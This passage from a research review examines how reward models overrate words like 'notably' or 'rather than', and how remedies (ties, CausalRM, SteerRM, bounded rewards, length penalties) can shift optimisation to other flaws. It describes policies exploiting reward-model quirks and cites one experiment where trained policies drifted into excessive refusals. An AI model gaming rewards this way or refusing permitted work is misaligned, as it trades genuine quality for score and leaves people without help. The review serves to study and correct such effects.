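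Instructions also affect phrasing. UltraFeedback added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt for each answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that instructions to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, compared with instructions to be helpful. Because the principles were assigned at random, the instructions must have caused the difference. Developers who used such instructions to generate training examples could spread these constructions without intending to.

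### How strong is the case for each feature?

| Feature | Raters prefer it? | Reward models favour it? | More common after preference training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | No, in the only direct test | Not tested | Not separated from SFT |
| Other words typical of AI writing | Perhaps slightly, as a group | Not tested | Yes in Llama, but not separated from SFT |
| "rather than" | Yes in three of four datasets | Yes in four related models, less clearly for 2019 sentences | No in Tülu 3 |
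| English "not X but Y" | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mandarin "not X, but Y" | No clear preference after adjustment | Yes in some models | Yes in two families |

The case that reward models are the source is weakest for "delve", the best-known example. They could still be responsible, since nobody has tested raters who hadn't already heard about the word, but the evidence so far barely distinguishes their effect from that of SFT. For the other single words, a small preference among raters is plausible but unproven.

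The best evidence that reward models overrate an English phrase is for "rather than". Preference training seems more likely than not to have contributed to the phrase's rise in commercial models, but Tülu 3 shows that such training doesn't always make a model overuse it. The evidence for "rather than" can't be assumed to apply to "not X but Y", which GPT-4o's labels tended to penalize.

The Mandarin construction partly meets the second and third conditions, so the case for it is about as strong as the case for "rather than". But the reward models that favoured the construction weren't used to train the models in which it became more common, so the link between the two conditions is weak.

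## Which remedies work, and does optimisation then find another word?

Developers can try to remove a verbal habit without knowing exactly how it arose. They can change the preference data, repair the reward model, weaken the optimisation or correct the finished model. But many tests of these remedies only check whether a repaired reward model ranks a fixed set of answers more accurately. They don't train a policy against that reward model, so they can't show whether the policy would pick up a different habit.

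### Counterexamples and ties

In the "notably" example, 400 counterexamples would cancel the word's credit, but 600 would turn it into a 0.29-point penalty, and the policy would start to avoid the word even where it fits.

A *tie* is a gentler correction. It is a pair of equally good answers that differ in the suspect feature, and training treats each as equally likely to win. For a reward model that detects only the word, 400 ties would lower the credit from 1.14 to 0.71, and 10,000 would lower it to 0.07. Ties are less efficient than counterexamples, but no number of them can turn the credit into a penalty.

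*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reports that some ties are much more useful than others. If a model scores the two answers of a tie $m$ points apart, training on the tie pushes the scores together with a strength proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect, and a gap of 1.14 points produces about ten times the push of a gap of 0.1. The paper's simpler method therefore trains on the ties with the largest gaps, which in effect means scoring many minimal pairs and keeping the ones the model gets most wrong.

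In one of their tests, an emoji acts much like a magic word. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, in which the safe answer always won and usually contained more copies of the emoji. In the test pairs, the safe answer usually contained fewer. The training data also included ties, each pairing a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. The model reached 68.4% accuracy on the test pairs with 500 selected ties, compared with 59.3% with 500 randomly chosen ties. On a second task, choosing between two hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. Because both sides of each comparison used ties, these results show the benefit of selecting ties but not how much ties help overall.

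The method requires changing the feature without changing the answer's quality. Deleting an emoji is easy, but deleting "for example" from an answer that goes on to give one may make the answer worse. If it does, labelling the pair a tie would teach the model to ignore a real difference. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties. In their experiments, they knew which features were spurious because they had planted them.

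### Repairing the reward model

An early remedy, ODIN (2024), splits the reward into a quality component and a length component so that developers can train the policy on quality alone. It only addresses length, and a version for magic words would need a separate component for each suspect word.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that doesn't require a named feature. A reward model normally condenses the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. CausalRM turns the list into two parts. Only the first part affects the score, and training limits how much information it can hold. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' choices from the other part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. The network must also reconstruct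 the original list from both parts, which discourages it from discarding information.

It isn't obvious why this should remove a spurious feature. "Notably" predicts the raters' choices in the training data, so the second predictor would tend to push the word into the part that determines the score. The limit on information may help, because the word adds little once the model can recognise care, but this is a guess.

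CausalRM did well in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. In the test pairs, they added it to 30% of both. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two other methods, GoalRM and InfoRM. Like CausalRM, InfoRM limits the information available for scoring, but it doesn't split that information into two parts. The last two columns of the table come from separate experiments on mathematics, without the planted phrase.

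| Reward model | Dialogue pairs, ordinary data | Dialogue pairs, planted phrase | Mathematics pairs | Policy's accuracy in mathematics after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 74.0% |

The standard model was about as accurate as if it had always chosen the answer with the phrase when only one answer contained it. If the phrase was added to each test answer independently, this would be the case in 42% of pairs. A model that always chose that answer, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would be right 62% of the time. CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

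However, the planted-phrase test used fixed pairs, so it doesn't establish whether a policy trained against CausalRM would have learned to write the phrase. Accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor guide to how well a trained policy performs. In mathematics, InfoRM ranked pairs only 1.8 points less accurately than the standard model, but the policy trained against it got 48.0% of answers right, down from 66.9% before PPO. InfoRM was a baseline in someone else's paper, though, and better settings might have helped.

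Another approach edits a finished reward model without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and the same answers in plain text. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. One of the highly ranked features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

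They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a collection of correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The edit raised average accuracy from 46% to 54% when the incorrect answer had the better formatting, and lowered it from 88% to 83% when the correct answer did. A model unaffected by style should do about equally well in both cases, but the gap only narrowed from about 42 points to 30, so most of the preference for style remained. Some of the 30-point gap may be due to length, which also varies in RM-Bench and which the edit didn't target.

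In a cruder edit, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers. One Skywork model then reached 82% accuracy when the incorrect answer was better formatted, but only 21% when the correct one was. The edit had turned a preference for formatting into an even stronger aversion to it. The more selective edit avoids this, but it still requires someone to name the feature and produce matching examples. The RM-Bench results also cover only fixed pairs of answers.

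Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models in an *ensemble*. If one model out of five gives "notably" 1.14 points and the others give it nothing, averaging the scores cuts the credit to 0.23, and taking the lowest score removes it. If all five learned the same credit from the same imbalanced data, both methods leave it at 1.14. An ensemble might have helped in the translation experiment, where three separately trained scorers led to three different habits, including "in accordance with". Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

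### Weaker optimisation and bounded rewards

Using a larger β or stopping training earlier limits the growth of every habit, even ones nobody has identified, but it limits real improvements just as much. If 2% of careless answers contain "notably" at the start, keeping that share below 5% would require a β of about 1.2. A real improvement worth 1.14 points would then become only 2.6 times as likely relative to the alternative. In the length experiments, the policies trained with a larger β lost to standard PPO more often than they won. A KL penalty can also fail altogether if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

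A *bounded reward* limits how much a policy can gain by accumulating flaws. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study bounded rewards in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. One such reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer beats a reference answer, which can't exceed 1. Suppose an answer starts level with the reference and the reward model adds 1.14 points for every "notably". The first "notably" raises the probability by 0.26, from 0.50 to 0.76. The second adds 0.15, the third 0.06 and the fourth 0.02.

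This should work well against endless repetition, but much less well against a word that appears once per answer. At β = 0.05, the gain of 0.26 is still enough to raise the share of such answers containing "notably" from 2% to about 78%. Greedy-advantage-aware PPO, the method tested on "Nietzsche", may also miss small bonuses.

### Filters and instructions

Developers can also target the words directly, as OpenAI did with its instruction to Codex and its filtering of training data. An instruction only hides the habit. Filtering can prevent the next model from imitating it, but reinforcement learning can bring it back if the word still earns a higher reward.

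Suppose filtering reduces "notably" from 2% of the reference model's careless answers to 0.1%. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy would use the word in 23% of its careless answers, compared with 86% without the filter. At β = 0.1, it would use the word in 99% even with the filter. Filtering therefore works best when the reward is also repaired, or when filtering makes the word so rare that the policy hardly ever samples it.

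### How one word can replace another

Lamparth and colleagues object that any remedy aimed at a single feature may shift optimisation to another feature that the reward model overrates, because the policy still learns to maximise an imperfect score. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how optimisation could replace one word with another. Suppose an answer can open with "Notably", "Importantly" or neither. Neither word improves the answer, but the reward model gives 1.14 points for "Notably" and 1 point for "Importantly". Suppose also that β is 0.2.

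| Opening | Before training | After training, both words overrated | After training, credit for "Notably" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notably" | 2% | 60% | 0.5% |
| "Importantly" | 2% | 30% | 75% |
| Neither | 96% | 10% | 24% |

The repair lowers the share of answers with a pointless opening only from 90% to 76%, though it would look successful to anyone who counted only "Notably".

Substitution is a risk when features tend to exclude each other in the reference model's answers, as the two words do in this example because they compete for the same position. If the words appeared independently, removing the credit for one would leave the frequency of the other unchanged, and if they tended to appear together, both would become rarer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may add to the risk, because the remaining differences in reward count for more once one source of variation disappears.

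### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues define substitution in terms of features, which are measurable properties of an answer, such as its length. A feature is *spurious* if it gives no further information about the true reward of the test answers once we know the prompt and the other features. The reward model's *reliance* on a feature is the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the scores.

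A *single-axis mitigation* is any change that reduces reliance on one feature. The standard version subtracts the feature times its coefficient from the score. This makes the reliance exactly zero on the data used to calculate the coefficient, so a check on the same data always appears to succeed.

The outcome depends on two comparisons between the policy optimised against the original reward model and the one optimised against the repaired model.

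| True reward after the repair | Other spurious features unchanged on average | At least one other spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| The same | No visible effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The definition counts decreases as well as increases, so a repair that improved the answers and also happened to make them less sycophantic would be a "contaminated success", which seems too harsh a name.

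The central proof shows that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even with the true reward of every test answer. The proof keeps the test set, reward model, repair and true reward the same, and constructs four reference models that each lead to a different one of these outcomes.

A simplified version with three features (quality, length and confidence) shows how this is possible. Suppose they have a joint normal distribution in the reference model's answers, the true reward is quality, and the reward model adds $c$ points per unit of length. Removing this credit changes the optimal policy's average value of a feature $\phi$ by

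$$-\frac{c}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\phi, \text{length})$$

Removing the credit improves quality if the reference model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. Confidence changes only if it correlates with length in that model's answers. These two correlations therefore determine which of the four outcomes occurs, and they can't be measured on a test set of answers from other sources.

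The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Test-set scores can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. The proof also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the reference model, as they do in standard benchmarks.

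*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, a published repair, subtracts the part of each score that length would predict. In their retest, the strength of the correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04, averaged over five reward models. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and there the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

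The consequences were small. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, the repaired versions' choices beat the original versions' choices in 48.2% to 51.2% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. A second repair, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity, won more than half the comparisons for four of the five models, with a best result of 54.4%. So some repairs still work under this amount of optimisation, though the test didn't measure other spurious features.

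### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies against a modified reward, which was a Skywork reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They used GRPO to train four policies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at each of three values of λ. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, which requires the model to write its own answer. The policies also output a confidence estimate for each TriviaQA answer.

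| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policies also became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty must have caused both changes. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the accuracy of 41% runs from 29% to 52%.

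Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, with confidence replacing length. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy, so a simpler explanation is that the penalty directly made the answers worse.

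The penalty was also stronger than it needed to be to correct the increase in length. Without it, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, while λ = 8 made them 22 tokens shorter than at the start. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when developers punish length rather than just stop rewarding it.

Other evidence suggests that the policy had many other flaws in the reward model to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model, which tested 17 suspected flaws by rewriting answers without changing their length. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 of the features, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official, although a language-model judge gave lower ones. In another experiment they cite, policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem appeared to be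 excessive refusals. That experiment didn't compare the number of refusals with and without the penalty.

However, optimisation doesn't always replace a penalised feature with another that is correlated with it. In 14,375 answers to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty might therefore have encouraged sycophancy, but sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

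None of these experiments removed the credit for one word and counted which other words became more common. It is therefore reasonable to worry that optimisation will find another magic word, but this has not been established.

### Testing the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to certify a successful repair. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, including two where the fall appeared in the retest with 64 answers. Twelve others measured an improvement in the policy's answers but didn't report the necessary changes in other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the policy's quality. The published evidence therefore can't rule out substitution, though the survey doesn't show that these remedies failed.

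They recommend optimising against the original and repaired reward models in the same way, using either best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO, then comparing the two sets of answers for correctness and for at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should use at least two reference models from different families, because the proof shows that the same repair can have different results with each. They should also report how widely the scores vary before and after the repair, since a change of scale acts like a change in β.

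If quality falls, developers can repeat the test with only part of the correction. An improvement would mean that the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

For magic words, it would also make sense to compare the frequency of every word and common phrase, which could reveal the rise of "Importantly" even if nobody had suspected it. Minimal pairs could then test whether the reward model favours the new word or the policy uses it more for some other reason.

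The check takes less compute with best-of-N. Selecting from 64 answers to each of 512 prompts requires 32,768 answers, but every reward model can score the same ones. However, best-of-N can miss rare words. A word that appears in 2% of answers will be in at least one of the 64 for about 73% of prompts, but a word that appears in one answer in 10,000 will be in at least one for fewer than 1%. Best-of-64 also corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, far less than many PPO runs reach.

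Reinforcement learning can uncover rarer habits, but it takes much more compute. Testing the original and repaired reward models with each of two reference models, with four runs per combination, would take 16 training runs. That is feasible with a 3-billion-parameter model but expensive with a leading commercial one. Even four runs may not give a precise result, as the wide interval for TriviaQA shows.

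The check can also miss problems. Checking a list of features can only rule out substitution among those features, and averages can hide a word that becomes more common on some prompts and rarer on others. Correctness is a poor measure of quality for open-ended writing, and a language model used as the judge may overrate the same phrases as the reward model. The result also depends on the choice of prompts, since a test that left out the Nerdy system prompt would have missed most of the goblin mentions by OpenAI's models.
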